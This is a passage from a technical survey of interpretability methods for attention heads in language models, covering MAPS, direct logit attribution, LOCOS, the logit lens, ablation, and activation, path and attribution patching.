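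*Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) also reports that this step gave better results than raw embeddings, and used it to identify one head that maps an object to its broader category and another that tends to copy. There is no general rule for when to include the step. An analyst who tries both versions and keeps the clearer one should say so, because trying both makes a head more likely to look meaningful.

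Gould and colleagues also found a pattern in the table that they were not looking for. When the head in Pythia-1.4B attends to an item in a sequence, it gives higher logits to later items than to earlier ones. Its weights therefore favor larger numbers in general, as well as the next number.

The table covered only numbers, days and letters, so it missed much of what the head does on ordinary text. Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 random passages and measured where the head's direct contribution improved the model's predictions. Succession accounted for 38% of the improvement. The head also completed acronyms, for example by promoting "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". The label "successor head" still fits, because on 64 passages that called for the next item in a numbered list, this head contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

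### MAPS: scoring every head for a relation

Gould and colleagues searched for a single relation. Elhelo and Geva (2024) generalized the approach in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. Their method, MAPS, can score every head in a model for any relation that consists of token pairs.

Elhelo and Geva built on work by Dar and colleagues, and compare MAPS with a 2022 method by Millidge and Black, who split the weights of heads and feed-forward layers into singular vectors, projected these onto the vocabulary and asked a language model to interpret the resulting lists. Elhelo and Geva object that such lists do not show which input leads to which output. Research on the singular vector approach has continued, mainly for feed-forward layers, as in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*.

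To use MAPS, the analyst collects pairs (s, t) that express a relation R, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo) for "country to capital". The relation score is the share of pairs for which t is among the k highest values in row s:

φ_R(M) = (number of pairs in D_R with t among the top k of row s) / |D_R|

where D_R is the set of pairs. In the four-token table with k = 1, the top value in the row for "France" is "Paris", which is right. The top value in the row for "Egypt" is also "Paris", which is wrong. The head gets one of the two pairs, so its score is 0.5. With k = 2, "Cairo" would count as well and the score would be 1.

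A head can also suppress a relation, for example by lowering the logit of a country's capital. To measure this, Elhelo and Geva reverse the signs in each row before taking the top k, so the most strongly suppressed tokens come first.

They applied MAPS to 20 relations in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama 3.1 models. The relations fall into four categories: algorithmic (a word to its first letter), knowledge (a country to its capital), linguistic (an adjective to its comparative) and translation (English to Spanish). They kept only pairs in which both words were single tokens in the model's vocabulary, which left about 30 to 450 pairs per relation.

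They set k to 10 for most relations and to 1 for copying. For the Llama models they used 25 and 3, because Llama's larger vocabulary often has more tokens for the same word. It has about a dozen for "water", counting capitalised forms, forms with punctuation and foreign words such as "agua". They passed the embeddings through the first feed-forward network for all models except the larger Llama, where raw embeddings worked better.

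Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. To justify this low threshold, they replaced each head's OV matrix with a random one that had the same average and spread as the real matrices in its layer. In five of the six models, no random matrix reached the threshold for any relation. In the sixth, GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

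This baseline shows that random weights are very unlikely to score 15%, but a head could reach that score without matching each input with its own output. The Pythia models were tested on 32 pairs of countries and capitals, so a head that promoted the same ten capitals for every country would get 10 pairs right and score 31%, about twice the threshold. The Llama models were tested on 45 pairs with k set to 25, so a head that promoted the same 25 capitals for every country would score 56%, while the highest score of any head in Llama-3.1 8B was 49%. The problem is worse for "noun to pronoun", because there are so few pronouns that a single list of ten tokens could cover nearly all the answers.

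Some heads clearly do more than this. The best head in Pythia 12B scored 97% for capitals, which no fixed list of ten could achieve. For heads with lower scores, a simple check is to pair each country with another country's capital and recalculate the score. If the score hardly changes, the head promotes capitals in general.

### Comparing the scores with running models

A table made from embeddings may not match what the head writes when it processes text. Elhelo and Geva therefore ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". They projected each head's output at the last token onto the vocabulary and calculated the same score from the result, once with the head free to attend anywhere and once with its attention restricted to the last token. The table gives some of the correlations between the embedding-based and prompt-based scores across the heads of Llama-3.1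 8B.

| Relation | Attention restricted | Attention free |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Country to language | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 |

With attention restricted, the two scores differ mainly in that the head reads the actual residual stream in one and a processed embedding in the other. The high correlations suggest that, for most of these relations, a token's vector in the middle of the model still contains much of what was in its embedding. Elhelo and Geva note that some of the lowest correlations are for relations that no head implements well. The best head for "work to location" (for example, "chef" to "kitchen") scored only 10%.

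The fall from 0.67 to 0.36 for "word to last letter" could have two causes. Elhelo and Geva suggest that a head may switch its operation depending on the context. The head may instead attend to other tokens, such as an attention sink, and so write little about the word. We can distinguish these explanations using the attention pattern, but not the OV matrix.

MAPS uses only single tokens, but many names span several. Elhelo and Geva repeated the test for 11 relations in three models, keeping the single-token scores but using inputs that the tokenizer splits. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than before or fell by no more than 0.05, and the largest fall was 0.13. Earlier layers apparently combine enough of a long name at its last token for the head to process it much like a single token.

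Elhelo and Geva also removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation and asked the model questions that depend on it. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads. They also tested the model on other relations after removing the high-scoring heads, to see whether the damage was specific. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Heads removed | Before | High-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed | Other relations, before and after |
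|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Object to superclass | 75 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.90, 0.87 |
| Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

Removing 75 heads from Pythia 12B eliminated its ability to name capitals but left its performance on other relations unchanged. This is good evidence that ranking heads by their weights picks out heads that matter for the task. It does not support the 15% threshold, however, because only 31 of those heads passed it for capitals, and the other 44 scored between zero and 15%.

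The method's predictions were less accurate for the Llama models. Removing 154 heads from Llama-3.1 70B left its accuracy on pronouns at 0.98, and removing 54 from the 8B model raised its accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation from 0.94 to 0.97. These models may have other ways to reach the answer, or they may not use the highest-scoring heads. A high score shows that a head could help with a task, but not that the model depends on it.

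### Heads with several functions

A single table can contain several relations. The head in the four-token example scores 0.5 for "country to capital" with k = 1, but it also maps "Paris" to "France" and "Cairo" to "Egypt", so it scores 1 for the reverse relation.

Elhelo and Geva found that in GPT-2 xl, 38% of the heads that implemented any relation did so in more than one of the four categories. The share was 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models. Between 20% and 36% of such heads, depending on the model, suppressed at least one relation.

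These counts depend on which relations the analyst tests, and some overlap arises because the relations themselves are similar. For example, a head that retrieves facts about countries could score for both capitals and languages. To tell whether a head has separate functions or one broad function, an analyst would have to examine the structure within the table, for example with the singular directions that *Beyond Components* uses to separate computations within a head.

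In the Llama models, heads that share keys and values often had the same relations, or one head suppressed what another promoted. This is unsurprising because heads with the same W_V read the same information from a token. Such heads may therefore not be independent examples of a function.

Elhelo and Geva also applied MAPS to GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had identified three heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence and two that suppress it. They recovered the functions of all five from the weights, found other relations in each head, and identified 21 more heads that copy names. Six of the 21 were already known as backups, which take over when the main heads are removed.

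### Describing a head without choosing a relation

Relation scores can find only what the analyst thought to test. An obvious alternative is to read the largest entries in the table, as Dar and colleagues did, but Elhelo and Geva point out two problems with this. Tokens with long embeddings tend to get large entries whatever the head does, and the largest entries may all come from a few rows. They therefore choose the rows first, using a saliency score that measures how much the OV matrix lengthens or shortens a token's embedding:

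σ_t = ‖e_t W_V W_O‖ / ‖e_t‖

For example, if the embedding of "week" has length 2 and the matrix turns it into a vector of length 3, its saliency is 1.5. In GPT-2 xl, the pairs chosen by saliency had almost nothing in common with those chosen by the size of the entries.

Elhelo and Geva took the 30 most salient tokens for each head, listed the five outputs the head promotes most for each token, and asked the language model GPT-4o to describe any pattern. One head in Pythia 6.9B mapped "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Another mapped medical terms to body parts, such as "retinal" to "eye" and "ACL" to "knee", though it also mapped "scalp" to "brain".

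GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last layers. Five graduate students checked the answers for 272 heads. In 80% of cases, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students could not see.

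These figures imply that GPT-4o reported a nonexistent pattern in about 17% of all heads, so the share with a visible pattern is probably closer to half than to 62%. When a pattern did exist, the students rated fewer than 2% of the descriptions as poor. The pipeline is therefore more reliable at describing patterns than at detecting them. Running it on random matrices would show how often it reports patterns in noise. This is a real risk, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw themes in most random directions.

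### What the table leaves out

Every method in this section assumes that the head's input and output can be expressed in terms of tokens. Zhang and colleagues call this the main limitation of projecting onto the vocabulary. The assumption is least likely to hold in early layers, whose output later layers process further. *VISIT* (2023) compared the tokens that heads promote with those that the whole model predicts, and found that the overlap grew with depth, apart from a drop in the final layers. MAPS found most of its relation heads in the middle and upper layers. It may have found fewer in early layers mainly because the method works less well there, rather than because the model does less of its work there.

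Even in later layers, some operations do not correspond to pairs of tokens. Elhelo and Geva give idioms and information about position as examples. The meaning of "kick the bucket" does not belong to any of its tokens, so no row of the table can show what a head does with it. A head that scores low on every relation may therefore still do something.

The formula also omits the biases that some models add to the values and to the output. Because attention weights sum to one, a constant added to every value vector adds the same vector to the head's output whatever the head attends to. This shifts every row of the table by the same vector and can change which tokens are in the top k. Elhelo and Geva included the value bias when they calculated scores from running models, and the correlations were still high, so the omission probably matters little for most of the relations they tested.

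The table's largest omission is the QK matrix, so it shows what the head would write if it attended to a token, but not whether it ever does. In GPT-2 small, one head has a score of 0.88 for copying names. When Elhelo and Geva ran it on "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promoted the name in 23% of cases. When the prompt contained examples of names being repeated, the figure rose to 92%. The weights were the same in both cases, and Elhelo and Geva suggest that the head's attention to the name may change with the context.

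An analyst can combine the table with the singular vectors of the QK matrix to see which properties of a token attract the head's attention. But those properties may come from earlier layers, and Wen and colleagues' theorem on single matrices is a reason not to infer what a whole model does from one part of it. The table is most useful for generating specific predictions, such as "this head will promote the capital when it attends to a country", which the analyst can check on real prompts.

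## Measuring what a head adds to a particular answer

Running the model on a prompt gives the analyst the head's output for that prompt, which an OV table does not show. Direct logit attribution then measures how much that output contributes directly to the logit of a particular answer.

### A head's share of a logit

At the last position, the final residual stream x is the sum of the token's original vector e, the output a_h of each head and the output m_l of each feed-forward layer:

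x = e + Σ_h a_h + Σ_l m_l

The last normalisation divides x by a number ρ that measures its size. The model then takes the dot product of the result with the unembedding direction u_y of each token y. The analyst can fold the normalisation's fixed weights into u_y, which gives

logit(y) = (e · u_y + Σ_h a_h · u_y + Σ_l m_l · u_y) / ρ

Each head's direct contribution is a_h · u_y / ρ. If the analyst keeps ρ at its value from the run, the contributions add up to the logit, apart from any constant biases. Gao and Gao (2026) used this sum in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* to check their recordings of Qwen3-4B. The recorded contributions matched the model's preference between two answers to within 0.045 on average.

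The sum is exact, but it doesn't show how far the logit would fall without the head, because ρ would change too. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 20, and removing its output makes ρ 1% smaller. The other contributions add up to 19.5, and dividing by the smaller ρ raises this to 19.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 0.5.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for every head in GPT-2 small. They subtracted the head's output from the final stream, normalised again and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. The direct contributions differed from these changes by 49% of the average change. The error disappeared when they fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation, but fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a different model.

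### Comparing two answers

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a head can raise an answer's logit without making the answer any more likely. The difference between two answers' logits avoids this problem. It equals the difference between their log probabilities, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out. To find a head's contribution to this difference, the analyst replaces u_y with u_a − u_b, the difference between the two answers' unembedding directions.

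Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this measure to study indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, with names chosen at random, the right name's logit was higher than the wrong one's by 3.56 on average. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, although its average probability was only 49%. Much of the remaining probability went to other words, which are irrelevant to the choice between the names.

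A toy model in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) shows how the two measures can rank heads differently. One of its two heads mostly wrote the sum of the two names' directions, and the other mostly wrote the right name's direction minus the wrong one's. In a made-up example, the first head might add 2 to both names' logits, while the second adds 0.5 to the right name's logit and subtracts 0.5 from the wrong one's. The first head then contributes four times as much as the second to the right name's logit. But the first contributes nothing to the difference between the logits, while the second contributes 1.

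Using the difference also reduces the normalisation error, because the change in ρ rescales the whole quantity the analyst measures, and a lead of 3 is much smaller than a logit of 20. If a head contributes 0.5 to that lead and ρ again shrinks by 1%, removing the head lowers the lead by 0.47. Baroni and colleagues tested single logits, so their 49% may overstate the error for differences.

The choice of rival answer determines what the analyst can find. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* notes that comparing the two names assumes the model will predict a name. To study how the model comes to predict a name, an analyst could compare "Mary" with a word such as "the".

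Comparing a head's contributions across prompts can also reveal a rule that a single prompt could not. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies direct logit attribution to heads in a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. It splits the puzzles by whether a digit already appears in a column, then averages one head's contributions in each group. When the digit is present, the head lowers the digit's logit for every cell in that column and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns.

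### Splitting the contribution by source token

A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its direct contribution is also a sum over those tokens. Token j contributes

c(j) = A(i, j) (x_j W_V W_O) · u / ρ

where u is either one answer's direction or the difference between two. The toy head at the start of the report used the same calculation, without ρ. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives an efficient way to do it: pass the answer direction back through each head's output matrix once, then take its dot product with the stored value vectors. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up the results over whole spans of a prompt, which shows how much each of two sources of text contributed to the next token.

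Attention weights alone are sometimes a good guide to what a head adds to an answer. In the name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues found, attention to a name had a correlation above 0.81 with the head's output along that name's direction. The two can differ when a head writes something other than what it reads.

### LOCOS

Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), which Gema and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses these contributions to find heads that retrieve information from a long text. The researchers hide a relevant passage in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and ask a question that requires understanding the passage. In their example, two heads both read from "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki". The first gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", while the second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3 towards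 the answer. LOCOS therefore ranks the second head higher, although ranking by attention would favour the first.

The score has three steps. First, for each token the model generates that belongs to the correct answer, LOCOS calculates every source token's contribution:

φ(j) = A(i, j) (x_j W_V W_O) · u_y

This is the formula for c(j) without the division by ρ, so the 1.3 is not an amount in logits. Gema and colleagues argue that leaving out the normalisation does not change how heads rank at a given step. Leaving out ρ does not change the ranking, because ρ is the same for all heads, but the normalisation also has fixed weights that differ between dimensions, and leaving those out could change it.

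The second step compares the relevant passage with the rest of the text. If the passage has n of the N available tokens, the contrast is

Σ φ(j) inside the passage − n / (N − n) × Σ φ(j) outside it

In an illustrative example, the passage makes up 12 of 3,000 tokens and contributes 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the contrast is 4.7 − 0.23, or about 4.5. Most of this head's push towards "Yuki" comes from outside the passage, but a token in the passage contributes, on average, about 20 times as much as a token elsewhere.

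The contrast cancels anything a head writes equally from every position, such as a general preference for common words. But a head that raised the logits of all the characters' names equally whenever it read the passage would still score well without helping the model choose "Yuki". A comparison between two answers would cancel that effect.

The third step averages the contrast over all correct answer tokens in the tests the model passed. A high average means the head tends to contribute more from the relevant passage than from elsewhere. Each test needs only one run of the model.

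### Testing the heads that LOCOS selects

To check whether the selected heads matter, Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with its average over a sample of texts. The head still produced an output, but the current token's query no longer determined where it attended. They tested the models on 800 new questions and scored each answer by its overlap with the correct one.

In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top five LOCOS heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.321, while disabling the top five by the retrieval score left it at 0.406. With 50 heads disabled, the score was 0.000 for LOCOS and 0.292 for the retrieval score. Disabling random heads never lowered it below 0.358. Disabling LOCOS heads also brought the score close to zero in four of the other five models, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, and to 0.077 in the fifth, Qwen3-32B.

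LOCOS differs from the retrieval score in more than one way, so the researchers also tested a version that kept the contrast but replaced φ(j) with the attention weight. The table gives some of the scores after disabling the heads that each version selected. A lower score means that disabling the heads did more damage.

| Model | Heads disabled | LOCOS | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
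| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

On Qwen3-8B, the attention-only version did much better than the retrieval score's 0.292, so about half of LOCOS's advantage came from measuring what heads write and half from other changes, such as comparing the passage with the rest of the text. The two versions were about equally effective on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, but the attention-only version did better on Gemma-3-27B. Gema and colleagues tried using the tuned lens to correct LOCOS for the effect of later layers. This closed much of the gap on Gemma-3-27B when they disabled many heads, but it made the first few choices of heads worse. It is still unclear why the attention-only version did better on that model.

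One objection to these tests is that LOCOS selects heads that push towards the right answer, so disabling them might lower the score whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues therefore disabled the heads with the lowest LOCOS scores, which they describe as contributing strongly to the answer from outside the passage, and performance stayed close to normal. This only partly answers the objection, because a head also gets a negative score if it reads the passage and writes against the right answer, and disabling such a head shouldn't make the answer worse. A cleaner control would disable only heads that push towards the answer mainly from outside the passage.

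Disabling the top LOCOS heads left the models' performance close to normal on questions they could answer from memory, such as which country Paris belongs to, and on simple sums such as 47 + 23. The models therefore don't need these heads for every kind of answer, but because the questions are short, this test can't distinguish heads that specialise in retrieval from heads that help with long texts more generally.

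The heads also affect tasks other than questions about meaning. In five of the six models, disabling them harmed the model's ability to copy an answer word for word from a text, though less severely. On two other tests with long texts, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20. Across the six models, disabling LOCOS heads did the most damage in only 6 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

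Activation patching gave a different list of important heads. Gema and colleagues ran each model with the passage removed or scrambled, restored one head's activation from a normal run and measured how far the right answer recovered. Only 2 of the top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B, and 3 of the top 10 in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the LOCOS top 10. That overlap is more than chance would give among hundreds of heads, but too small to treat a high LOCOS score as evidence that a particular head is necessary. Gema and colleagues recommend treating the selected heads as important collectively. Patching can also miss important heads when others supply the same information, and it takes roughly a hundred times as much computation.

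### Early heads and the logit lens

Direct logit attribution multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix, ignoring any later layers. If a later head or feed-forward layer reads that output and turns it into an answer, the method credits the later component. It therefore tends to favor late heads.

Gao and Gao measured how much credit moves in this way. They gave models sentences labeled with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and asked for the label of a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, most of the heads that look up the matching label are in layers 21 to 29. With twelve labeled examples, the correct label's logit was ahead by 0.68. Heads in those nine layers directly added only 0.14 to this lead, while heads in the last six layers added 0.66 and the late feed-forward layers subtracted 0.11.

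In another experiment, they changed one example sentence from pleasant to unpleasant or the reverse, which lowered the right label's lead by 1.80. Inserting only the outputs of 20 lookup heads from the changed prompt into a run on the original prompt lowered the lead by 1.08. When they kept the last six layers from responding to the new outputs, the lead fell by only 0.39, so a little over a third of the heads' effect reached the logits directly. The same test in Llama-3.2-3B showed no sign that the effect depended on later layers. An analyst therefore can't correct for indirect effects by scaling every model's results by the same factor.

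The logit lens applies the same projection to the whole residual stream after each layer. The 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, by nostalgebraist, introduced it. Its reading after a given layer is the sum of all direct contributions up to that point, apart from a different scaling factor. In GPT-2, the readings often started as nonsense or rough guesses and moved gradually towards the final prediction. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate guess was "oreceptor" and the final prediction was "oregressive".

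Each layer adds to the residual stream, which makes it easy for a model to use similar directions across layers. But as the post points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still make the same predictions, and the lens would then show nothing meaningful. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the lens shows no interpretable predictions before layer 21, although the tuned lens does.

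Even when the lens works, it can miss information that the model will use later. The post describes a prompt that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers. Before then, the model must have stored information about the word in a form that did not yet promote it as the next token. Direct logit attribution would give little credit to a head that wrote this information.

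This bias probably does not fully explain why LOCOS heads are concentrated in late layers. In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads that share keys and values were all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. The top ten heads found by patching, which includes effects through later layers, were also between layers 22 and 35 in that model. On Gemma-3-27B, the tuned lens left most of the top heads in late layers and added two from layer 11.

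### Outputs that later heads erase

Direct logit attribution can also give a head too much credit, if a later component removes what the head wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers. To follow a head's output b through the model, they measured how much of it remained in the residual stream r:

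projection ratio = (r · b) / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means none of it remains along its original direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90% of the output.

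Janiak and colleagues then hid the first head's output from the value inputs of the erasing heads. The ratio stayed at 0.91, which shows that most of the erasure depended on those heads reading the output and writing its negative. The early head may still have been useful, because components between it and the erasing heads could read its output before the erasure.

The contributions still add up to the right logit because the erasing heads get roughly opposite scores, but the early head's score is misleading by itself. Across 30 samples of text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution to the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens.

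Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts that made the early head look important. Given one of them, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model preferred "bottom" to "top", and direct logit attribution gave the early head a high score for this preference. But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score barely changed, even over 300 different passages. The same test changed the scores of other high-scoring heads a great deal. The early head was therefore adding much the same vector whatever the prompt, and that vector happened to favor "bottom". This shows that the head was not using the prompt to choose the answer, though part of the vector may have survived the erasure.

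Janiak and colleagues recommend testing on prompts with different right answers. If the right answer is "bottom" for half the prompts and "top" for the other half, a constant push towards "bottom" counts for the right answer in one half and against it in the other, so it cancels in the average. They also recommend activation patching, which takes later components into account.

Their example concerns one head in one small model, so it does not show how common erasure is. Erasure may help explain why LOCOS gave high scores to several first-layer heads in Gemma-3-12B but patching did not. Gema and colleagues suggest that later layers may cancel what these heads write, or that other heads may compensate when patching changes only one at a time. Their results cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

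## Removing and swapping a head's output

Direct logit attribution measures what a head adds to the logits while the rest of the model stays fixed. To include the response of later layers, an analyst changes the head's output during a run and lets the model continue. Ablation removes the output, and activation patching replaces it with the same head's output on another prompt. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call the resulting change in the logits the total effect, as opposed to the direct effect that attribution measures.

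### What to put in the head's place

To ablate a head, the analyst runs the model on a prompt, overwrites the head's output before it reaches the residual stream, and lets the later layers run as usual. The result depends on the replacement. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the right answer's logit on one prompt, 2.4 on average over similar prompts, and 1.0 on another prompt drawn at random. If no later component reacts and normalisation stays fixed, the three common replacements give these results:

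| Replacement | Loss in the answer's logit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.0 | Everything the head writes |
| Mean over similar prompts | 0.6 | What the head writes on this prompt beyond its average |
| Output from a random prompt | 2.0 | The difference from an output that ignores this prompt |

Zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output. If a head always writes roughly the same vector, later layers may depend on it as a constant, and removing it can disrupt them even if the head carries no information about the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in their study of indirect object identification, so they replaced outputs with their means instead.

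A mean preserves whatever is constant across the prompts being averaged, so the choice of prompts matters. Every sentence in the task uses one name twice, so a mean over those sentences would preserve the fact that a name repeats, which the model needs for the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar the same. But a mean can also be a vector the head never produces. For example, if a head outputs 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half, its mean is zero.

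Resample ablation, the last row of the table, replaces the head's output with one it actually produced on another prompt. It needs many draws, because any one replacement may happen to suit the original prompt or contradict it. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts and still saw large differences between them.

Zero ablation also tends to shrink the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the change in a token's logit when nothing else responds:

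change = (ρ/ρ′ − 1) × logit + (ρ/ρ′) × change in the head's contribution

Here ρ and ρ′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation. If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and ρ/ρ′ is 1.04, the logit changes by 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08, so it rises even though the ablated head supported it. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. For another head in that layer, they looked at the 2% of tokens it supported most. The normalisation factor shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 99% under mean ablation and on 91% under resample ablation.

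### Patching in two directions

Activation patching makes the replacement more specific. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. The analyst stores a component's activation from one run, inserts it into a run on the other prompt, and records how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Patching components that respond only to what the prompts share, such as the English language or the fact that a location comes next, should have no effect.

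The analyst runs the model on a clean prompt, where it shows the behaviour under study, and on a corrupted prompt. Denoising inserts an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether it restores the behaviour. Noising inserts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether it breaks the behaviour.

These two experiments can identify different heads. Suppose heads A and B both feed a later component C, which produces the answer. C needs the right information from both heads in an "and" circuit, but from at least one in an "or" circuit.

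| Circuit | Component patched | Clean activation restores the answer? | Corrupted activation breaks the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | No | Yes |
| A and B | B | No | Yes |
| A and B | C | Yes | Yes |
| A or B | A | Yes | No |
| A or B | B | Yes | No |
| A or B | C | Yes | Yes |

Restoring A alone in the "and" circuit fails because B is still corrupted. Corrupting A alone in the "or" circuit does nothing because B still supplies the answer. An analyst using only noising would therefore miss both heads in the "or" circuit, and one using only denoising would miss both in the "and" circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda's real example of "and" is a later head that depends on an earlier one, and their example of "or" is a set of redundant heads.

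A successful restoration shows that an activation is sufficient to recover the output, but not that its component produced the output alone. In another of their examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation brings "Prize" back without restoring the head. The head still matters, because the stored activation already includes its contribution.

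The corrupted prompt determines which information the experiment can trace. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for a prompt that introduces John and Mary and then stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". They include these:

| Names in the corrupted sentence | Right answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The answer and its position |
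| Mary and John … Mary | John | The answer, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the names, and the fact that one repeats |

Small changes to the prompt are better for finding out what one head tracks. Prompts for confirming a whole circuit should vary everything the proposed explanation covers. Some early work instead corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that with only slightly less noise than one well-known study used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing for patching to restore.

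### Patching one connection

Ordinary patching changes the input of every later component, so it cannot show which of them passed the effect on. Head A might influence the answer only through head B, or it might influence the answer directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the effect. Patching A alone can give the same result in both cases.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these cases. It tests the connection from one sending head to one receiver, such as the query of a later head or the final residual stream:

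1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the changed prompt, storing all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the changed prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, let the feed-forward layers recompute, and record the input that would reach the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver responds normally.

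The change in the answer measures how important that connection is. A "direct" path here may pass through feed-forward layers but not through other heads, so the term is broader than "direct effect" in logit attribution, which also excludes paths through feed-forward layers.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Each patch requires a run of the model, and path patching requires more than one for every pair of components. Attribution patching estimates the result from a gradient instead. If a is a head's output and m is the measure of performance, then

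estimated effect = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

The analyst computes the gradient on the clean prompt. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give an estimate for every head.

The estimate assumes that m changes linearly between the two activations. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimated and actual effects for connections between components were fairly weakly related (R² = 0.27). The estimates were typically about twice as large as the actual effects. For one connection examined in detail, m changed fastest at the clean activation, so the gradient there overstated the total change.

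Attention can cause the opposite error. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and the score of one is 8 points higher, which gives it an attention weight of 0.9997. A patch that lowers its score by 10 would reduce the weight to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003. ACC++ avoids this problem by using integrated gradients. *AtP* (2024) instead recomputes the softmax exactly when patching queries and keys, and uses the gradient only for what follows. To check for components that the estimates missed, it sets aside those with large estimates and patches random groups of the rest. If no group has much effect, the rest probably contain no important component, unless effects cancel within groups.

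### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small is the standard example of these methods. They used 15 templates to generate sentences like the earlier one, in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. On these sentences, the model scored the right name an average of 3.56 logits above the wrong one, and this was the baseline. They made the changed prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, then worked backwards from the model's answer.

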